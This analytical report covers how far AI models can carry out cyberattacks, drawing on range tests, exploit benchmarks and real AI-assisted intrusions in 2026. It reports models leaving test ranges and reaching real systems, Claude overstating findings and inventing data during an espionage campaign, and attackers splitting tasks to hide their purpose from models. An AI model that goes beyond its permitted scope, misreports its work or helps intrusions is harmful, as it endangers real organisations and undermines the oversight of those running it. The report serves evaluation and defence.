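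Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team to detect and respond to intruders, so the agents could fail repeatedly without anyone locking them out. In the earlier example, one retry per step raised the chance of completing 32 steps from 19% to 92%. If a defender notices one in five failed attempts and ends the attack, that chance drops to about 68%.

Other tests suggest that avoiding detection is still a weak point. In Irregular's evaluation, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, so evasion barely improved even though network attack performance improved greatly. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an evaluation by the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, tested agents on open ranges modelled on company networks. The agents could sometimes get past a machine's defences, but they left warning signs. They also struggled with long sequences of steps after the first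 break-in, and their results varied widely from run to run. These agents came from the first half of 2026, so their trouble with long sequences may not apply to the Astra models.

Zero Energy is also smaller than most corporate networks, and has no cloud systems or real users. A small network gives an intruder fewer ways in, but also less to search and remember. A large company's network would produce far more irrelevant output, so Zero Energy, though a hard test of hacking, may be a fairly easy test of memory.

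GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but its true success rate could still be well below 100%, even on this network. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row about 5% of the time. More importantly, all twelve runs attacked the same network. If AISI and its partners made one serious oversight, every run could have exploited it, and the perfect score would be weak evidence of how the model would do on another network. Running one test on each of a dozen different networks would better show how widely the ability applies.

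AISI also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. This makes sense for measuring ability, because refusals would hide what the model can do, but it means the results overstate what an ordinary customer could achieve. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attack as large as Zero Energy would need the model to keep cooperating for hours, and OpenAI reports that Astra also resists bypass attempts better over longer runs. OpenAI offers a version of GPT-6.2 with fewer cyber refusals only to approved security users, and still monitors them.

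AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". It thinks the models can probably do more than they did on Zero Energy, because a perfect score doesn't show the limit of their ability. It also says that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

### The "Critical" rating

OpenAI rates its models' hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which safeguards a model needs. A model is rated Critical, the highest level, if it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. It is also rated Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

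OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, a level below Critical. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it said that preliminary test results were strong enough that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating. In the system card for the next generation, published on 17 November, OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol Critical. AISI says its results support a Critical rating for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

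Zero Energy is relevant to the second way of reaching the threshold. The models planned the attacks themselves, and AISI had left no route for them to follow. It is more debatable whether the network counts as a "hardened target", because it had stronger controls than AISI's earlier ranges, but the models began inside it and there were no active defenders. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets, but not in "fully hardened" ones. The two findings are compatible if Irregular's hardest targets were better protected than Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra's ability would then lie somewhere between beating a well-configured network with no defenders and beating the best-protected systems in use.

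### When an agent leaves the range

A range result is valid only if the agent stayed inside the range. In August 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had sometimes gone outside the simulated network in another cyber test, where its task was to retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

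Going outside the simulation could cause harm, and it also makes scores harder to interpret. An agent that gets the answer this way may have shown considerable skill, but it hasn't shown that it can complete the intended attack path. A tester who counts only successes would score it the same as an agent that completed the path.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests in response. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of runs and a review of how AISI designs its tests. AISI had resumed most of the paused tests by the start of October. It kept internet access off throughout testing on Zero Energy, so an outside shortcut is much less likely to explain those results.

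### What changed between the models

The contrast between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models is the most striking range result that bears on memory. A longer context window can explain little of it, because GPT-5.6 Sol could already process close to a million tokens. If AISI gave all three models the same harness and limits, the rest of the contrast must come from changes in the models themselves, which could include better use of memory.

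The jump from no successes to a perfect score may also make that change look more sudden than it was. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 2.8 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's. If GPT-5.6 Sol needed 2.8 times as long as GPT-6 Astra, its median run would take about 118 hours. Any time limit between the medians for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol would then turn a steady improvement in speed into a jump from 0% to 100%. Increasing GPT-5.6 Sol's limits until it either succeeded or stopped making progress would help to show whether this happened.

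Better recall may have contributed. Suppose an attack on Zero Energy depended on four findings and the agent had no way to recover a lost one. At the two models' recall rates near a million tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol would recall all four in about 30% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in about 86%. These rates don't fit the results very well. If nothing else went wrong, GPT-6 Astra would succeed 11 times in a row only about 19% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol would fail 12 times in a row only about 1.5% of the time.

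If the harness kept the context shorter, recall probably mattered less. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. At that rate, forgetting alone would reduce an attack's chance of success to about 30% only if the attack depended on about 14 findings, none of which could be recovered once forgotten.

The behaviour AISI describes also suggests that more than memory improved. An agent needs a record of its experiments to do research over many hours, but a record doesn't supply a good hypothesis or a working tool. On Irregular's short challenges in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, where long memory should matter much less, GPT-6 Astra also scored 100%, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 85%.

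The two checkpoints of Mythos Preview make a closer comparison, because they are versions of one model and probably have the same context window. The newer one completed Cooling Tower for the first time, most likely because of further training, which could have improved its hacking, its planning or the summaries it wrote for itself. Starting both checkpoints halfway along the path with the same complete notes would help to separate these explanations. If the older checkpoint then did as well as the newer one, the difference would come from how well each found and kept information during the first half. If it still fell behind, better notes alone would not have been enough for it to match the newer one.

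## Combining flaws in real software

An agent can take over a simulated company network using stolen passwords and careless settings, without combining two software flaws, so doing this doesn't show that it can build an exploit chain. Most of the published evidence on exploit chains has appeared since April 2026, when Anthropic first described Claude Mythos Preview. It shows a large and sudden improvement. The developers and testers who explain the improvement mostly credit reasoning and coding skill, and none credits a longer context window.

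### Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6

A single flaw in an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the machine, is rarely much use to an attacker when the usual defences are on. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported nearly a dozen cases in which the model combined two, three or four flaws to go from an ordinary account on a Linux machine to full control of it. The model also combined four flaws in a web browser.

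In May, Anthropic published a second report, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). It distinguishes three abilities: finding a flaw, turning it into a primitive (a dependable capability such as reading any part of a program's memory), and combining primitives into a complete attack. The last two concerned Anthropic most.

Opus 4.6 found a set of flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more attempts. Both models attacked a test program that imitates part of Firefox without its sandbox, the barrier that confines an attacker who has taken over one part of the browser. A real attack would have needed at least one more flaw to escape the sandbox.

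Anthropic also ran both models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, and graded the worst crash on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets. This success rate is low, but a single success may be enough for an attacker.

In another test, the model received a list of 100 known Linux flaws and picked 40 that looked exploitable. More than half of its attempts to exploit those 40 succeeded. One exploit that required several flaws took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

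Carlini and colleagues also report failures. Several thousand scans of the Linux kernel found flaws that an attacker could reach over a network, but Mythos Preview couldn't exploit any of them remotely. It also failed to build a working exploit for a flaw in software that runs virtual machines. For the most serious browser attack, which went from a web page to the operating system's kernel, Anthropic's researchers helped the model extend an exploit it had built by itself.

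### Selected cases and fixed denominators

A case report can establish that a model did something once, but not how often it would do it again. Anthropic doesn't say how many times Mythos Preview tried to build a chain on Linux, so we can't calculate a success rate from its dozen successes. The search that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD shows why the number of attempts matters. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find the flaw. The search took about a thousand runs, which together cost just under $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings.

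Published examples can also leave out a model's best work. When Anthropic published its April report, developers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found, and Anthropic withheld the details of the rest. It described the exploits it could discuss as the simplest. For some of the others, it published cryptographic fingerprints, which will let readers confirm later that Anthropic had particular documents in April, but they don't show whether the exploits in those documents work.

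Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that Mythos Preview's gain was much clearer in exploiting flaws than in finding them. It combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that the model was 7 months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations rose to 262% above the 2025 average in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in model credits to Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and developers access to Mythos Preview for defence. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with similar funding, and AISLE's results with small models support this possibility. On curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

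Higher spending explains the gain in exploitation less well, because benchmarks give every model the same tasks and limit on effort.

### ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests how far models can get in exploiting 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the agent receives the vulnerable program, a short description of the flaw and the developers' fix, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. It has 300 turns to gain as much control as it can with V8's standard defences on.

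The benchmark divides progress into 16 capabilities in five tiers. In the lowest tier, the agent only has to run the faulty code. Next it has to trigger the flaw, then gain control inside V8's sandbox, then reach memory outside the sandbox, and finally run code of its choice. Automatic checks confirm each capability without a human or model judge. Each model had three runs per flaw, and the table counts the flaws on which at least one run reached each stage.

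| Model | Triggered the flaw | Control inside the sandbox | Access outside it | Ran its own code | Average cost per run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6 |

Most models could trigger many of the flaws, and several could gain some control inside the sandbox. Mythos Preview was clearly better than the others at escaping the sandbox. Cheng and colleagues report that it ran its own code on 21 flaws rather than 18, because they include a second set of runs in which the harness prompted the model to keep going or wrap up.

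The two reports disagree about who ran the tests. Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic ran all the Claude models and sent the transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified the results. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic supplied credits but took no part in the measurements. Later government tests make the dispute less important. In July 2026, a joint team from UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the most capable US models ran their own code on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

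The joint team was assessing Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. It scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The scores give credit for partial progress, so they aren't success rates, and Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code. Yet it completed AISI's simulated network, The Last Ones, in one of ten attempts. Evidently, a model can have some ability to follow an attack path through a weakly defended network but very little ability to exploit hardened software.

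ExploitBench tests chaining only indirectly, because each task starts from one flaw. The agent has to build one capability on another, which requires planning and remembering earlier results, but it may not have to combine separate flaws.

### A perfect score and newer flaws

By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen solutions in its training data, since the benchmark's 41 flaws are public, as are exploits for some of them. To guard against copying, Lee and Brumley's checks change the program's memory layout between rounds. A copied exploit with fixed addresses therefore fails, and 429 submissions in the main tests earned no credit for this reason. A model that remembers the general method could still adapt it.

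OpenAI therefore built its own version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. According to the website noze.it, OpenAI scored GPT-6 Astra at 39.0% on this version. With only 20 flaws, the margin of error could be about 20 points either way, which is far too small to explain the drop from 100%.

Contamination could explain the drop, but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. According to Epoch AI, the original 41 were all known or strongly suspected to let an attacker run code. OpenAI describes its 20 only as high-severity, and some may not let an attacker run code. The improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is better established than the perfect score, because GPT-6 Astra also did much better than the older model on the new flaws, while writing far less text.

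During those tests, GPT-6 Astra found two zero-days and combined them in an exploit chain, which is much closer to combining weaknesses than what the benchmark requires. In separate expert-led assessments, it built one chain that broke out of a hardened browser when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI rated the model Critical partly because of those cases. Like Anthropic's cases, they were reported without a count of failed attempts.

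### ExploitGym and the effect of speed

*ExploitGym* (2026) covers more kinds of software than ExploitBench. Its 898 known flaws come from open-source programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The agent receives an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to run unauthorised code. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 120 and Opus 4.6 on 15. The software's standard defences were off for these results, and turning them on lowered success substantially.

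The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the flaws can be exploited in this way. Mythos Preview solved 17% of all 898 tasks, or about 27% of the possible ones if 65% of the flaws are exploitable. It sometimes used a different flaw from the one it was given. Counting those attempts raises its total to 226 and Opus 4.6's to 36.

ExploitGym's two-hour limit favors fast models. Lee and Brumley note that the number of turns varied about eightfold between models, so a fast model could try many more ideas than a slow one. ExploitBench limits turns instead, which removes most of this advantage. Mythos Preview's lead was larger on ExploitBench, so speed is unlikely to explain much of the lead.

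A limit on turns doesn't limit tokens, however, because a model can write more in each turn. Mythos Preview's runs on ExploitBench cost nearly seven times as much as Opus 4.7's, perhaps partly because of higher prices and partly because of longer runs. When the harness added its prompts, Mythos Preview's average cost rose from $204 to $299, but the number of flaws on which it ran its own code fell from 18 to 16, so more spending of that kind evidently didn't help.

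### FrontierCyber

Benchmarks built on known flaws can't show whether a model would have found them. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* gives the agent a real system, such as a phone, a database or a web service, and a goal, such as reading a protected file. Irregular plants no flaws and supplies no route to the goal. A hidden string that the agent can get only by reaching the goal confirms success. Some challenges use old software with known flaws, but many use current versions, where the agent has to find new flaws.

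GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular sorts the challenges by predicted difficulty:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Most Medium and Hard challenges remained unsolved. The predicted difficulty levels don't look very accurate, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular has to guess the difficulty because nobody knows the solution beforehand. The total of 86 is therefore more informative than the success rate at any one level, though the lack of any success at the Elite level suggests a real limit.

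GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. One let an attacker run commands on a server through a widely used database system, and another let a phone app with read-only access to text messages change or delete them. A third gave the model control inside a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so this was only part of what a full attack would need.

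Some FrontierCyber challenges test chaining. Irregular reports that an unnamed model reached private information on a phone through a new chain of several flaws. It also considers the expected length of the chain, among other factors, when predicting a challenge's difficulty. If Irregular published success rates by the number of flaws each solution used, FrontierCyber would be much more useful for judging whether models have improved at combining flaws or mainly at finding and exploiting single ones.

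### Cloudflare's account

Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of how a company divided such a search. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, used Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its code repositories. It reports that the model could combine minor flaws, which would normally sit in a backlog, into one serious exploit.

Other leading models found a fair number of the same flaws. They would describe a flaw and explain why it mattered, then stop before building the exploit. This is some of the best evidence against a memory explanation, because these older models ran in the same harness and still had the flaw in context when they stopped. But Cloudflare only describes this behavior. It gives no counts of chains, attempts or failures, and it doesn't publish the older models' runs.

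Context limits caused trouble earlier, during the search itself. Cloudflare first tried pointing an ordinary coding agent at a whole repository. It estimates that in a repository of 100,000 lines, one session could usefully cover perhaps 0.1% of the places where an attack might be possible before the context window filled up. Compaction could then discard findings that would have mattered later.

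At ten tokens a line, 100,000 lines of code are about a million tokens, roughly enough to fill the largest current windows. A tenth of a percent of that code is 1,000 tokens. Cloudflare may not have been counting lines, but the comparison suggests that investigating code takes up far more of the window than the code itself. At the same rate, a window ten times as long would raise coverage only to about 1%.

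Cloudflare replaced the single agent with a pipeline. One agent maps the code and lists narrow tasks, each pairing one kind of attack with one part of the program. About fifty agents work on these tasks at a time. A separate agent tries to disprove each finding, and others merge duplicates and check whether an outsider's input could reach the flaw. If it can, the pipeline creates new search tasks in the affected code. Cloudflare found that many agents on narrow tasks covered more ground than one agent trying to be exhaustive, and that models reasoned better about whether code was faulty and whether an attacker could reach it when asked the two questions separately.

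### One wide view or many narrow searches

A model could chain flaws successfully because it has much of a program in context at once and can detect how distant parts interact. An agent could also do so by running many narrow searches and combining the results later.

A model can't view the largest programs all at once. If the FreeBSD kernel's 35,000 files averaged 3,000 tokens each, they would total 105 million tokens, about a hundred times the largest current context windows. Anthropic also divided the work. Its harness had the model rank files by how likely they were to contain flaws, then started a separate agent on each promising file. Each agent could open other files but didn't have to read the whole program.

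The findings take up much less space than the code. If narrow searches produce 500 findings of 200 tokens each, one agent could read all 100,000 tokens in a single call. It would still need good judgement to see which of the 124,750 possible pairs are useful.

The list is only as good as the reports, though, and filters can remove a detail that matters only in combination with another. Cloudflare tunes its harness to report too much, which produces more false alarms. Anthropic had a final agent screen out flaws that were real but minor, which makes sense for deciding what to fix first but may discard parts of a chain.

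That screening makes it less likely that Mythos Preview built its Linux chains from a finished list of flaws. It may instead have started with one flaw, worked out what else the attack needed and searched for that. Anthropic set up its test on 40 known Linux flaws this way, giving the model one flaw and letting it use others if necessary. An agent that starts with one of the 500 findings has 499 others to consider instead of 124,750 pairs, and it can look for the specific kind of flaw the attack still needs. Keeping track of the first flaw and what is missing takes a few hundred tokens.

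Anthropic doesn't say how long the runs that produced the chains were, or whether each chain's flaws came from a single run. None of these tests directly compares one agent with a long context window to many narrow agents whose reports another agent reads. A tester could do this by running both setups on programs with known chains, using the same model and the same budget. A third setup, in which the model gets all the component flaws at the start, would show how often it fails to connect them even when it has nothing to find or remember.

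### Reasoning, coding or memory

Carlini and colleagues say Anthropic didn't specifically train Mythos Preview to write exploits. They attribute the ability to "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". Autonomy could include keeping track of a long task, so they may partly mean better use of memory. But they don't mention a longer context window, and they didn't run an experiment to separate the effects of the three improvements.

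Lee and Brumley think the public models failed on ExploitBench because of limits in their reasoning rather than their budget, since failed runs stopped making progress at very different points instead of clustering at the 300-turn limit. Mythos Preview succeeded on 18 flaws in the main tests, even though the harness did nothing to manage the models' context.

The stalled runs don't completely rule out memory problems as a cause. A model can overlook an earlier result that is still in its window and then stall with plenty of turns left. Some models also gave up early. With prompts to continue or to submit partial work, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws, up from 13, so at least some of its failures weren't caused by memory problems or a firm limit on reasoning.

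Lee and Brumley also ran GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own coding harness, Codex, which does manage context. That run is the nearest thing in these studies to a test of memory with the model held fixed:

| GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench | Control inside the sandbox | Ran its own code | Average cost per run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain harness | 13 | 0 | $51 |
| Plain harness with prompts | 22 | 0 | $67 |
| Codex | 20 | 1 | $10 |

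Codex did better than the plain harness, but so did a few prompts with no context management. The one extra success is too little to show a real difference at the top of the scale. The clear gain was lower cost, partly because Codex ended runs sooner. Lee and Brumley conclude that context management saves time and money, but that a lack of it doesn't seem to be what limits large-context models.

Their conclusion may not apply to longer attacks. The harness cut the output of each command to 2,000 characters, or about 500 tokens, so 300 commands would return only about 150,000 tokens. Models could run several commands per turn and also wrote text, which would add to the total, but many runs would still have fitted in a long context window without compaction. A search across a whole operating system would need far more memory.

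Newer models have also needed fewer tokens to achieve comparable results. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while writing about a third as many tokens. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on FrontierCyber would have cost substantially less than GPT-5.6 Sol's at the same price per token. An agent that makes fewer mistakes fills its context window more slowly and goes through fewer rounds of compaction, so better reasoning can reduce how much memory an attack requires.

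## What has been seen in real attacks

Attackers have used models to run large parts of real break-ins since at least mid-2025. Most public accounts come from Anthropic, which can examine how people used its own models, and from government agencies, which hear from victims. These accounts describe agents following long attack paths, and Anthropic has documented a few agents that kept notes from one session to the next. Exploit chains hardly appear in the accounts, and many of the attackers got in with stolen passwords or through weaknesses that defenders already knew how to fix.

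### Two campaigns in 2025

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The model explored networks, collected login details and chose which data to steal. It also read victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, in some cases more than $500,000. According to Anthropic's next report, the attacker began with stolen remote access to the networks and stayed closely involved throughout. Anthropic's summary doesn't mention any record kept between sessions, so it is only a presumption that the campaign used long memory.

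Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a much more automated operation. Anthropic detected it that September and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group attacked about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. People chose the targets and approved the main escalations, such as moving from scouting to exploitation or using stolen passwords to get further into a network. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

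The estimate is based on the pace, volume and pattern of requests. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the work. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting a database, and a person reviewed the work for 5 to 20 minutes. People therefore accounted for about 1% to 14% of the working time, but their contribution was probably more important than their share of the time, because they chose the target and decided when to attack.

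The use of long-term memory is well documented in this case. Claude kept files on the services it had found, the passwords it had collected and the progress of each attack, so campaigns could resume after a break without a person having to reconstruct what had happened. This saved the attackers labour, but it may not have made any new kind of attack possible, because a human team could have kept the same notes.

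The harness also stored the state of each attack and gave subagents small tasks that looked harmless on their own. This helped the attackers hide their purpose from Claude. A longer context window would have been of limited use to them, because they were deliberately keeping most of the attack out of the model's context.

Claude also overstated its findings, sometimes invented data, and reported passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. Better memory wouldn't have fixed these errors and could have preserved them. In one example, Anthropic mentions an "exploit chain" but names only one vulnerability, so the phrase may refer to the steps of a single exploit.

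### Anthropic's cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Mythos models. Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases, so they aren't typical.

| Attackers | Main ways in | What the models did | Memory between sessions |
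|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-speaking espionage group | Weak or stolen passwords, exposed control panels, some exploits | Searched for flaws around the clock and explored networks after break-ins | Documented |
| Russian espionage group | Phishing and stolen passwords | Automated much of the work, from phishing to data theft | Presumed |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group | Mostly stolen credentials | Did nearly all the work in one large theft | Presumed |
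| Russian-speaking criminal | Malicious instructions fed to an AI vendor's test system | Scouted and tested targets in parallel | Partly documented, as a running report |
| French-speaking hacktivist | A previously undocumented flaw in website software | Helped develop the exploit, scouted targets and reviewed code | Presumed |

The Chinese-speaking group's campaign is the most fully documented case of attackers using long memory. The group targeted roughly fifty organisations, and its agents saved target lists, stolen passwords, standing instructions and the state of each attack so that a new session could pick up in the middle of a campaign. The group also kept a growing knowledge base for its vulnerability research. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in a single month. Nobody has run the same search without the knowledge base, so it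 isn't clear how much it contributed. Anthropic describes the finished exploits as chains but doesn't say how many flaws each one combined.

One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen developer token, a kind of digital key, to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. An agent can produce a lot of text in that time. At the speed Vercel lists for GPT-6 Astra, a call that writes 500 tokens takes about 14 seconds, so an agent could make up to 770 calls in three hours. If each call added 2,000 tokens, the transcript would reach about 1.5 million tokens, more than the leading models can read at once. Even if the agent spent half its time waiting for commands to finish, the transcript would reach about 770,000 tokens. An agent may therefore still need compaction or notes in a fast attack, though the important findings would take up very little space.

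Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that orchestration (setting up agents and coordinating their work), rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. Much of this orchestration happens in the harness, so better harnesses could explain the finding at least as well as longer context windows.

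### ARTEX and the European Commission

Attackers no longer have to build such a harness themselves. ARTEX, an open-source framework released in the summer of 2026, uses language models to automate an intrusion from scouting to data theft. Its developer removed it from GitHub in October after reports of misuse, but copies and a commercial version remain available. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, according to an FBI alert of 13 November reproduced in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026).

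The alert links ARTEX to attacks on South Korean financial institutions, which exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. Attackers also used it after compromising a backup service, and tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 of the service's customers. The number of successful sign-ins may be much smaller.

The FBI says that ARTEX "significantly reduces the time required to chain attack techniques" (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). Some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. But attack techniques include scanning a network, logging in with a stolen password and copying a database, none of which requires a software flaw. In *FBI ARTEX Alert*, Todd describes the attackers as "logging in, not breaking in", because they often use access that the victim has already granted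 to someone. The FBI's statement is therefore evidence that ARTEX helps attackers combine techniques faster, but it doesn't establish that ARTEX can build exploit chains.

The European Commission may be the best-known victim. On 19 November, its spokesperson confirmed an "AI-generated cybercampaign" that the Commission had detected on 22 October (Cameron, 2026, *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack*). The Commission didn't name the tool, but POLITICO reported that the EU's cybersecurity service had identified it as ARTEX (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*).

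The attack reportedly disrupted payroll and other personnel systems for more than ten days. However, the Commission took several services offline as a precaution, so the length of the disruption is a poor measure of what the attackers achieved. The Commission found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data and knew of no ransom demand. It hasn't disclosed how much of the attack a model ran, and any use of long memory is presumed.

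*What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that no evidence has emerged linking ARTEX to the string of large outages in the United States that began in the same week as the FBI's alert.

### The NCSC's "marked rise"

On 24 November, the NCSC said that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency pointed to ARTEX and similar frameworks, which attackers run on cheap open models or on commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the agents' tools gave them nothing they couldn't typically get already. But the agents worked faster than people, searched more exhaustively and cost little to run. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks caused downtime, while others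 gave intruders a foothold for later activity.

Three weeks earlier, when the NCSC published its annual review, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The two statements are compatible if attackers are using AI for break-ins that they would otherwise have carried out by hand, because AI-assisted attacks could then become much more common without a similar increase in the total.

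The NCSC also describes the current frameworks as noisy and easy to detect. Investigators are more likely to recognise AI in a noisy attack than in a quiet one, so the reported cases may overrepresent crude methods. A skilled attacker with a better model might leave no obvious sign of having used one.

Sophos' *AI Is Compressing Cyberattack Timelines and Targeting Ungoverned AI Identities* (2026) similarly found that AI had not yet led to new types of attack. It also found that AI had shortened attack workflows from weeks to days and that more attackers were getting in through stolen or misused identities. Sophos sells protection against such attacks, so it had little commercial reason to play down their novelty.

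### Models that reached real systems during tests

In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that testers had told Anthropic's models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Across the four companies, most of the models got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

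The simple methods seen in real attacks may reflect how easy the targets were rather than the limits of the models. A model that can combine several flaws has no need to do so if an exposed password works. Claude Mythos 5, which took part in Anthropic's incidents, could probably have done something much harder, since the earlier Mythos Preview had already built exploit chains in laboratory tests.

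### The PHP flaws

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) says that news of the flaws leaked early, and that organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites.

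By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation. Website owners may have installed the fixes in time, attackers may have struggled to use the flaws reliably, or some attacks may have gone unnoticed.

The episode is good evidence that models can help find serious flaws in old and widely used code. It is much weaker evidence about chaining, because each flaw was already critical on its own.

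### Do attackers need chains?

If most victims are breached through known weaknesses, better chaining may not change much. The NCSC says that best practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. Even state-linked hackers often use flaws that the victim could already have patched. In RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne says that far too many significant incidents happen because organisations don't have the fundamentals in place. Suppose a criminal can choose among 10,000 companies, and one in ten has an exposed password or an unpatched server. With 1,000 easy victims available, the criminal has little reason to build a chain against the other 9,000.

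This argument is strongest for criminals who don't care whom they attack. A spy who wants documents from a particular ministry can't switch to an easier victim.

A chain can also consist entirely of known weaknesses. It might run from a forgotten key to an account with too many permissions, and then to an unpatched server. An investigator could truthfully report that none of the weaknesses were new, even if no human attacker would have found that route. The NCSC's finding covers the individual weaknesses and doesn't establish whether the combinations were unusual.

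Horne gives a reason to expect more such attacks, arguing that AI lets attackers find and exploit, at great scale, vulnerabilities "that have been tolerated for far too long". Organisations could often tolerate minor weaknesses because combining them took attackers more effort than it was worth. Suppose an expert charges $100 an hour and needs 20 hours to break into a company and steal data worth $1,000. The attack loses $1,000. If an agent can do the same work for $200, the attack makes $800, although the company's defences have not changed.

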